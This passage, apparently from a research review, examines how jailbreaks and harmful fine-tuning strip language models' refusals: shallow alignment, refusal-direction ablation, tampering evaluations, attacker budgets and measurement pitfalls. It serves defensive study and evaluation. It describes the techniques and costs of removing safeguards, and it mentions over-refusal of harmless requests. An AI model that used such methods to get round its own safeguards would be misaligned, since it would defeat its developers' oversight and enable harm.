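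A retrained model may also give better answers than a jailbroken one. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks built to evade classifiers to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, where guessing would score 25%. The weight edit by Arditi and colleagues lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a general knowledge test only from 79.9% to 79.8%. Simpler jailbreaks may reduce accuracy less than the two applied to Claude Opus 4, but they are easier for a classifier to catch.

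A provider learns a lot from watching people try to jailbreak its model. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, testers sent 695,000 queries to an older version of the classifiers and found 13 serious weaknesses, or one for every 53,000 queries. An account that sends so many suspicious requests is easy to notice. A fine-tuning attack doesn't need this trial and error on the provider's machines, because the customer uploads a single file, which may look harmless. But the provider can inspect the file and test the finished model before anyone uses it.

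Hosted models are also easy to patch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls is now blocked "in over 99% of cases" by a new classifier for Fable 5. A provider can loosen a classifier as easily. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five weeks later Anthropic cut the same model's biology blocks by about 85%, because too many of them had stopped legitimate work. A developer can't change weights that people have already downloaded, so it can improve only the next release.

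Classifiers outside the model are one of the few defences against both jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning. They keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model through a service because they do not depend on its refusals. However, a probe reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning changes, so the provider has to check that the probe still works on each tuned model. Wei and colleagues also point out that a filter must be about as capable as the model it guards, or it will miss requests and answers in forms that only the model can read. Fine-tuning could teach a model such a form.

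### Two problems or one weakness?

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks can be treated as separate problems because resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. A model resists jailbreaks if no prompt, or at least no known prompt, gets a harmful answer from it with its current weights. This doesn't show that the model would still refuse after fine-tuning changed those weights. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly ranks direct requests as the easiest attacks to defend against, followed by attacks through the model's input, with fine-tuning attacks the hardest. Attackers can also combine fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques, as FAR.AI describes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, and this combination is often the strongest attack.

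The opposing view is that both attacks succeed because safety training changes very little in the model. If so, repairing that one weakness thoroughly enough should help against both. Two findings from 2024 are the main support for this view.

#### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the opening of a model's answers. When they gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then compared the chat model's predictions with those of the pretrained model at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly on the first few tokens and much less after that.

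A short calculation shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; \times\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose that before safety training, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest, given that token, has a probability of 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if anything supplies the first token, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.9.

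Qi and colleagues tested this on a chat model and on a pretrained model with no safety training. The chat model normally refused almost every harmful request, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. When they started the pretrained model's answer with the opening of an apologetic refusal, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%.

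Standard training methods do little to make a model safe beyond the opening of its response. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises them.

This explains why the automated search by Zou and colleagues only needs to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. It also helps explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens of each answer had the largest effect on the weights. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

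In a further experiment by the same team, training the model on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal reduced the success rate of both jailbreaks. It fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, and from 36.5% to 18.4% for the automated search. The training also reduced the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, though less thoroughly in several cases. Making refusals deeper therefore defends well against prompts but only weakly against deliberate retraining.

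The other experiment changed the fine-tuning objective so that training could hardly alter the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then had a success rate of only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the opening matters in both attacks. But only whoever runs the training can impose the constraint, so it doesn't protect weights that an attacker has downloaded. Not all attacks depend on changing the opening, either. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) demonstrates one that uses harmless data and leaves the initial refusal in place.

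Developers may be able to make a model more resistant to both kinds of attack by changing how they pretrain it. Li and colleagues inserted short verdicts throughout the pretraining text, marking the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. This model resisted both prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks better than a conventionally trained one. In a smaller, artificial test about invented drugs, a model trained without explicitly harmful text still gave in to 30.6% of attacks that supplied the opening of its response, and to 43.2% of attacks after harmless fine-tuning. Adding the verdicts reduced these rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. Because one change helped against both attacks, the results support the view that they exploit a shared weakness. However, even the larger model had only 1.7 billion weights, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a model the size of a commercial system.

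#### One direction inside the model

Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction *r* in the space of possible activations. Removing it means setting each activation's component along *r* to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, if *r* points along the first axis, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

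They did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous". The $5 weight edit has the same effect as removing the direction, but is permanent.

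Jailbreaks seem to act on this direction too, at least sometimes. Arditi and colleagues added an automatically found suffix to harmful requests and measured how strongly the activations of a small Qwen model pointed along *r*. The suffix reduced this measure to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tested only one suffix on one model, so the result is only suggestive.

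Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, but adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that control refusal, and the other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the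 request as harmful, which may partly explain why probes can catch jailbreaks that the model answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) confirmed that the basic method still works on two somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiments show that editing a model's weights to delete one direction can remove refusals, but not that ordinary harmful fine-tuning removes them in the same way. This is an important gap in the evidence for the shared-weakness view. Fine-tuning attacks may also differ from one another. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divides refusal into recognising a harmful request, beginning to refuse and completing the refusal, and finds that two fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 7B impair this process through different mechanisms.

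### Testing both views on 74 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same models. They started from the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They also took nine publicly available chat models based on Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. They ran 11 attacks on all of these models, five that used prompts and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

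For the unlearned models, they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for three of the methods to show the range. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
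| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, which scrambles the model's activations on the dangerous subject, withstood every prompt attack almost perfectly but lost nearly all its effect under tampering. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that withstood fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

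Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to reverse every unlearning method that preserved the model's usefulness, although their appendix also lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The dangerous facts must therefore still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning also took far less compute than the automated prompt search, needing between 1 and 16 forward passes through the model rather than between 5,120 and 25,600.

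Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each unlearned model's score. To see how the attacks relate, they used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that can reproduce most of a large table. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, the analysis would need nearly 11 factors. Three factors explained 89% of the variation, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

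This is weaker evidence for the shared-weakness view than it first appears. Success rates for the five prompt attacks were closely correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so a single factor could account for most of those. Correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker, and the largest factor seemed to separate fine-tuning on the target subject from everything else. The models were also not independent, since most were successive versions from eight training runs on one base model. A version that has suppressed more knowledge has more to regain under any attack, which by itself makes the results correlate. The analysis gave more weight to the models with the best unlearning, but this only partly corrects the problem. The figure for the nine chat models was even higher, at 96% for three factors, but nine models can yield at most eight factors.

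The results fit a position between the two views. Prompt attacks and tampering attacks reach the same suppressed knowledge, and some forms of tampering work similarly to a prompt, but deliberate fine-tuning goes further than prompts or other forms of tampering.

### Why tampering helps to predict unseen jailbreaks

An evaluator can never try every prompt, so the worst answer found in testing shows only that the model is at least that bad. Tampering with the model can give a cautious upper estimate of how bad it is. Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each model, they compared the more successful of the two with the best prompt attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65. AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. If a model withstands fine-tuning,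 a new prompt will therefore probably not elicit much either.

Milder forms of tampering also predicted which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks, and did so better than deliberate fine-tuning. Models that were more vulnerable to small changes to their activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights) or fine-tuning on harmless text tended to be more vulnerable to prompts too. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the success of AISI's private attack well.

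A plausible reason is that a prompt can influence an answer only through the activations it produces. In principle, someone who can set the activations directly can therefore recreate the effect of any prompt, along with many effects that no prompt could produce. Searching over activations is also easier because, unlike tokens, they can be changed by small amounts. If deleting a few weights or training briefly on encyclopedia articles restores suppressed knowledge, the suppression was fragile, and some unusual prompt will probably disrupt it too. Deliberate fine-tuning breaks fragile and robust models alike, so it gives a good upper estimate of what attacks can achieve but is a poor way to rank models by robustness.

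The evidence for refusals is weaker than the evidence for unlearning. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts on the nine chat models, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation with the prompt attacks in the main set. All 74 models also derive from one small model released in 2024. Success at recovering answers to the first set of biology questions was also a poor predictor of how models would do on AISI's own biology evaluation. An evaluator who wants to use tampering as a warning about prompt attacks should therefore run it on the specific harm in the threat model.

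## Writing down the attacker's access, aims and budget

A threat model specifies the harm and the attacker's access, aim, intent and budget. A defence that suits one combination of these may be useless against another.

### Access

An attacker can upload data to a fine-tuning service, download open weights, or steal private weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, groups theft with open release because in both cases the attacker holds the weights and can change the training method or the model's architecture.

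An attacker can fine-tune stolen weights in the same way as downloaded ones, but a developer that never planned to release its weights has little reason to make them resist retraining. The stolen model may well also be more capable than any the public can download. Most of the protection therefore has to come from ordinary security around the developer's servers.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add an attacker who publishes a LoRA add-on with hidden behaviour and waits for other people to attach it to their own models. They also note that an attacker may know the customer's task and data, the training settings, or the defence. A service provider can keep its settings and filters secret, but a developer that publishes its weights and a paper about its defence should assume that attackers will read the paper.

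### Aim

Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it a harmful skill it lacks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. To teach a new skill, an attacker needs examples that contain the missing knowledge, and probably many more of them. As a defence, filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text forces the attacker to put that knowledge back, but it doesn't make refusals harder to remove.

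The threat model should also state how good the attacker needs the resulting model to be. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Under that assumption, a defender can succeed either by keeping the model harmless or by making it lose its general ability when someone trains it on harmful data. The second defense doesn't stop an attacker who only wants offensive text and doesn't mind if the model can no longer do arithmetic.

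### Intent

Some people damage a model's safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who turns a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it. Huang and colleagues consider such accidents more common than deliberate attacks.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats accidents and deliberate attacks as separate problems. A careless customer doesn't look for weaknesses in a defence or try again with different settings when the first attempt fails. A defence that only slows the damage may therefore be good enough against accidents but nearly worthless against a determined attacker.

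Many people fall between these two groups. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reports that a February 2024 search of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, returned 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". People often made such models for fiction and role play, and the paper found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes. These are old keyword counts, so they are better evidence of demand than of harm. But a criminal can download a model that a hobbyist has stripped of its refusals, so the person who fine-tunes the model and the person who does harm with it may need separate entries.

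### A customer who uploads partly harmful data

The threat model in the survey by Huang and colleagues is for fine-tuning services. A customer uploads a dataset in which a share *p* of the examples is harmful and the remaining 1 − *p* is ordinary task data. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture looks for weights θ that minimise

$$p\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + (1-p)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$$

where the two terms are the model's average error on the harmful and the ordinary examples. The case *p* = 0 is fine-tuning on harmless data, so the same model covers customers who upload nothing harmful but still weaken the refusals.

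The provider controls the rest of the process. Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider has two datasets, one pairing harmful requests with refusals and the other pairing them with harmful answers. The second dataset must not overlap with the attacker's data, because testing a defence on examples used to build it would not show whether it works against new ones.

The share *p* alone is a poor guide to the danger. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama 2 7B on 5,000 examples with no defence in place. After training on only film reviews, the model gave harmful answers to 52.3% of harmful requests. This rose to 76.7% when 5% of the data was harmful and 80.2% when half of it was, so most of the increase came from the first 5%. They also kept the share at 20% and shrank the dataset from 5,000 examples to 100. This cut the number of harmful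 examples from 1,000 to 20, but the rate of harmful answers fell only from 79.4% to 65.5%. A threat model should therefore give both the number and the share of harmful examples, and shouldn't treat a small value of either as safe.

#### Would a customer frame the provider?

Huang and colleagues suggest an unusual motive for deliberate attacks, which is to frame the provider. A customer might upload harmful data so that the model, running on the provider's own servers, gives harmful answers and exposes the provider to legal action.

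This is possible but not very plausible as a main motive. The provider has the uploaded file and the customer's account details, so it could show where the harmful behaviour came from. The survey's example of the relevant regulation, California's SB 1047, never became law because the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can also try a jailbreak, which leaves no training file.

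The customer may simply want the harmful answers, and the hosted model gives better ones than any model they could download. Attack success rate is the right measure when the customer wants to frame the provider, because one shocking answer is enough, even if it is wrong. A customer who plans to act on the answers needs them to be accurate and specific, which a quality score such as StrongREJECT measures better.

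Huang and colleagues also question whether developers of open-weight models need to worry about harmful fine-tuning. They ask why people would attack their own copy of a model, and they doubt that the developer would be responsible for the results. A threat model therefore needs to specify whose losses count. The objection is fair if only the developer's legal losses do, but if injuries to other people are included, a model on a criminal's own computer matters as much as one on a company's server.

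### An attacker with a limited budget

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* builds its threat model around what the attacker can afford. The attacker has plenty of harmful data and can pay for *T* training steps, but not for training a large model from scratch. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness, *f*, and the highest score they will accept, φ. Let *M*\*<sub>*t*</sub> be the defended model after *t* steps of harmful fine-tuning. In slightly simplified notation, the model has strong resistance if

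$$f(M^{*}_{t}, D_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

and weak resistance if

$$f(M^{*}_{t}, D_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

A model has strong resistance if no amount of training can push its harmfulness above a threshold φ, and weak resistance if doing so takes more training than the attacker can afford. The paper suggests setting φ at the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. A looser standard would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but the paper doesn't count that as a real defence.

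A wrecked model would also pass this test, so the paper adds three more conditions. The first is stability, which requires the defended model to perform about as well as the original on ordinary text and tasks before any attack:

$$g(M^{*}_{0}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_{0}, D_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *g* measures performance and *D*<sub>ref</sub> is a set of harmless test data. Tamper Attack Resistance fails this condition because it left Llama 3 8B barely able to hold a conversation.

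A defence generalises if it works against harmful data the defender never saw. In the easier version, the attacker uses new examples of the same kind of harm. In the harder version, the attacker uses a different kind of harm, for example by training on answers to criminal questions when the defender prepared with toxic text. A developer can't guess every dataset an attacker might use, so a defence whose threat model covers "harmful data" in general needs evidence from the harder version.

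Trainability requires that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks *D*<sub>ok</sub>, and that this takes about as many steps as before:

$$g(M^{*}_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \varepsilon$$

The paper calls this condition optional because a model that nobody can retrain is safe from attackers. But it warns that honest users would then have their own reasons to break the defence.

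A small trial in the paper's appendix shows why meeting one condition isn't enough. It tested a defended version of Llama 2 7B Chat, with answers scored from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original model scored 1.22, so φ was set at that value. The defended model still scored 1.22 after 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, but by then it was producing strings of disconnected words. Although it had passed the stability test before the attack, it could not learn a new harmless task. The paper describes the trial as too short to establish even weak resistance.

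#### Comparison with backdoors and attacks on inputs

The same paper distinguishes harmful fine-tuning from backdoors and from attacks on a model's inputs, such as jailbreaks. An attacker plants a backdoor before the model's release and has to hide the trigger from the defender. Harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks both happen after release, but harmful fine-tuning involves further training, and according to the paper, the attacker doesn't need to hide it.

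That last point is true of downloaded weights but not of services. Huang and colleagues describe how researchers began designing stealthier datasets once OpenAI and Google started screening uploads. A threat model for a service therefore needs to specify what the provider inspects and how hard the attacker will work to evade inspection.

The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights, such as the $5 edit by Arditi and colleagues. Its 2026 successor, by Rosati and colleagues, also excludes attackers with the budget for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one.

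### What a training step costs

A limit of *T* steps says little until it has a price. If a step takes *s* seconds and the hardware costs *r* dollars an hour, an attack of *T* steps costs

$$C = \frac{T \times s \times r}{3600}$$

Suppose a defence holds for 10,000 training steps, each step takes half a second, and hardware costs $2 an hour. The training then takes 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours, and costs the attacker about $2.80. This is a trivial obstacle, even though 10,000 steps may look impressive on a graph.

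The hourly price is realistic. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives a cost of $75 to $150 for 76 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains most language models. That is roughly $1 to $2 an hour. The assumed half a second per step suits a small model. A very large model needs many GPUs at once, which raises the cost. The formula also leaves out the attacker's own time, which may well cost more than the hardware.

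Researchers often assume even smaller budgets. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), leading studies typically allow at most 250 steps when the attacker changes all the weights and 2,000 to 2,500 steps with LoRA. At the prices above, changing all the weights would cost up to 7 cents and using LoRA would cost less than 70 cents.

Strengthening a defence also stops helping at some point, because an attacker can instead take a pretrained model that never had safety training and teach it to follow instructions. *Token Buncher* estimates that this takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, or about $1,000 to $5,100 at $2 an hour. If a comparable pretrained model is freely available, few attackers will pay more than that to break a defence. The defence in the example would have to hold for 3.6 million steps, 360 times as long as it does, before breaking it cost even $1,000.

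### Two threat models filled in

In the first example, a tutoring company uses a fine-tuning service to train a chatbot on 5,000 past conversations with pupils. In the second, a developer releases the weights of a small chat model. The numbers are illustrative.

| Entry | Tutoring chatbot | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the damage | The company, by accident; pupils who plant bad examples in the logged conversations | Anyone with some skill and a rented GPU |
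| Access | The training data only | The weights and the published description of the defence |
| Aim | None, or a chatbot that answers harmful requests | A capable model that no longer refuses |
| Harmful data | 0 to 50 conversations (*p* from 0 to 1%) | Thousands of public examples |
| Control over training | A few settings, within the provider's limits | Everything, including direct edits to the weights |
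| Budget | Three training jobs | $1,000 of computing |
| Unacceptable result | More harmful answers than before fine-tuning | More harmful answers than at release, from a model that is still useful |
| What the defence must preserve | The quality of the tutoring | General ability and harmless fine-tuning |
| Outside the model | Jailbreaks; theft of the provider's weights | Training from scratch; distillation |

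For the chatbot, the most important value in the table is the lower limit of zero harmful conversations, because it means the company has to test the model's refusals after every training job, even if it is sure that its data is clean. The upper limit of 50 is only 1% of the data, but it is five times the number that Qi and colleagues needed when they trained on harmful examples alone. Ordinary examples may dilute the effect, but the company would have to measure by how much.

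The access entry can also become outdated. If the company uses OpenAI's service, it will no longer be able to start new training jobs from January 2027. If it finds weakened refusals after that, it can't fix them by retraining on the service and will have to filter the chatbot's answers or move to another model.

For the downloadable model, the budget of $1,000 comes from the lower estimate for starting with a pretrained model. It pays for 360 attacks of 10,000 steps each, so the defence must survive the strongest of these attacks, which is much harder than surviving a typical one. A threat model for stolen weights could reuse most of this column, but the thief might not know which defence the developer used, and the budget would need to include the cost of the theft.

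### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

A developer who tests a defence at only one learning rate implicitly assumes that the attacker can't choose another. Rosati and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one defended with Tamper Attack Resistance, at different learning rates. At the lowest rate, the defended model answered only 30.7% of questions about dangerous biology correctly after 510 steps, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. At a higher rate, it passed 60% after about 66 steps, compared with 20 for the undefended model.

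On a fine-tuning service the assumption can be reasonable, because the provider may set the learning rate itself. But *Antidote* (Huang et al.) reports that four earlier defences weakened as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data increased, and that customers' tasks sometimes needed a higher learning rate for good accuracy. A provider that keeps the rate low to protect refusals may therefore sell less accurate models. If customers can adjust the rate, as Microsoft's can, the provider can't rely on the assumption.

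The length of training causes the same problem. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer has to choose the defence before release, while the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the weights. They tested six defences on four models, attacking each combination at three learning rates for 3,375 steps. At the prices above, each attack would cost less than a dollar. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than at release, though the increase ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. Some defences were clearly better than others, but a threat model limited to a few hundred steps could have made several of them look better than they were.

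Authors also tend to leave out how many attempts the attacker can make. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that depend on a number called the seed. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that its defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed and failed within a single pass with another. If an attack works with only one seed in five, an attacker who tries ten seeds at $2.80 each spends $28 and has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

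The attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter more than any of these settings. Rosati and colleagues designed a defence that stopped ordinary fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried, then proved that an attacker who understands it can restore normal training speed by making the model larger. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Such a defence may still prevent accidents, so whether it is worth using depends on the intent specified in the threat model.

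*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests several of these choices explicitly, with separate results for attackers who change the learning rate, the training objective or the order of harmful and harmless data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that models built to resist fine-tuning can still give harmful answers under attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The access entry in a threat model for open weights therefore has to cover everything that a person with the weights can do.

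## Measuring how much fine-tuning weakens refusals

A threat model that rules out "more harmful answers than before fine-tuning" requires counting a model's harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. The result of this comparison can shift by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to the training data.

### Comparing a model before and after

A tester comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning should keep everything except the weights the same. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed within each comparison, because the prompt alone affects how often a model refuses. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8% with one of their system prompts and 5.5% with another. A tester who changed the prompt between measurements could therefore mistake a difference of almost four percentage points for an effect of fine-tuning.

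The test requests must also be absent from the training data. A model trained on the answer to a harmful request may just repeat that answer, which doesn't show that it will answer other harmful requests.

Chance also affects the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on harmless instructions, training each model five times per dataset and changing only the random seed. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model, trained with the same data and settings, fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. When given the same request for racist abuse, one tuned model scolded the user on one occasion and wrote the abuse on another. Fraser and colleagues recommend running the training several times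 and repeating the tests at every level of randomness that users can select.

The number of requests limits precision too. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *q* of *n* requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 16% on 330 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. A rise from 0.3% to 16% is therefore clear, but a single run in which one defence scores 16% and another 14% gives very little evidence about which is better.

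Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different graders. Even the trained grader that Fraser and colleagues used marked a request for political insults as fulfilled when the model had only predicted that the economy would be a disaster.

Longer training can also make harmfulness rates misleading unless the tester reports the model's utility too. When Qi and colleagues trained models for more passes through a harmless dataset, the harmfulness rate did not always rise further, probably because the overtrained models had become worse at answering anything.

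### The founding experiment and what has changed since

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on their own hardware. They measured the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers to their 330 requests that GPT-4 gave the worst grade. The table gives this rate before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) and Dolly (about 15,000) are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

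| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals nearly as much as fine-tuning on a hundred. Llama 2 required slightly more examples, but its harmfulness rate reached 80.3% with 50. Fine-tuning on examples of obedience was almost as effective, even though none of them contained anything harmful.

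The harmless datasets weakened refusals less. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. An average over 11 categories can therefore understate the damage in the category a threat model is about.

Both models are now obsolete, so the exact percentages don't describe current models. But deliberate attacks still work on models tested in 2026, and researchers have found more ways to carry them out. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists studies from 2025 in which reinforcement learning, or training on tasks for AI agents, also weakened safety training. It also lists a 2024 study in which a few harmful examples in one language compromised a multilingual model in its other languages, so an English test set is not enough for a model whose users write in other languages.

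The results for harmless data on newer models are more mixed. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, but outsiders can't tell whether these acted during training or afterwards. The same two datasets made the small open-weight models they tested substantially more harmful.

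### Forgetting refusals and relearning harmful answers

In the film-review experiment by Huang and colleagues, raising the harmful share of the 1,000 training examples made harmful answers more common but hardly changed accuracy on the reviews. After the same fine-tuning, Llama 2 without the team's safety training was somewhat more harmful than the version with it, so the safety training offered some resistance, but a large enough share of harmful data overcame it.

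Huang and colleagues give two accounts of the damage. In the first, the model forgets its refusals: its error on the refusals from its safety training rose with the share of harmful data. In the other, it relearns harmful answers that it already knew from pretraining. The two accounts fit into one equation. For a harmful request *x*, let *r* be a refusal and *h* a harmful answer, and let each *L* be the negative logarithm of that response's probability. Then

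$$\log\frac{p(h \mid x)}{p(r \mid x)} = L_{\text{refuse}} - L_{\text{harm}}$$

Forgetting raises *L*<sub>refuse</sub> and relearning lowers *L*<sub>harm</sub>, and both make the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal. Suppose the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal start at 1 to 1,000. If fine-tuning raises *L*<sub>refuse</sub> by 2 and lowers *L*<sub>harm</sub> by 3, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to roughly 1 to 7.

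The accounts partly overlap, because probabilities add up to one and a response can only gain probability if others lose it. But they make different predictions about fine-tuning that weakens a model by accident. When Huang and colleagues trained on film reviews alone, the error on harmful answers went up slightly, so the model was not relearning anything harmful. If harmless data does weaken a model, lost refusals are therefore the more likely reason.

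In that experiment, the film reviews did little damage of any kind, but in *Antidote* they left a model answering about half of all harmful requests. The learning rate may partly explain the gap. Huang and colleagues chose a low one for the survey, partly because it kept harmful answers from increasing much.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that a model's error on harmful content varies with its weights in much the same way before and after fine-tuning. It interprets this to mean that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it. If that is right, restoring refusals should be easier than teaching them from scratch. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the related idea of "elasticity", which holds that almost any training after safety training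 moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining uses so much more data than safety training.

### Harmless data or poor settings?

In 2025, researchers published evidence that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals by itself, and also evidence that the training settings are responsible. A company can fix the settings with almost no effort, but if the data is the cause, it has to change the data or repair the model.

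#### The case against the settings

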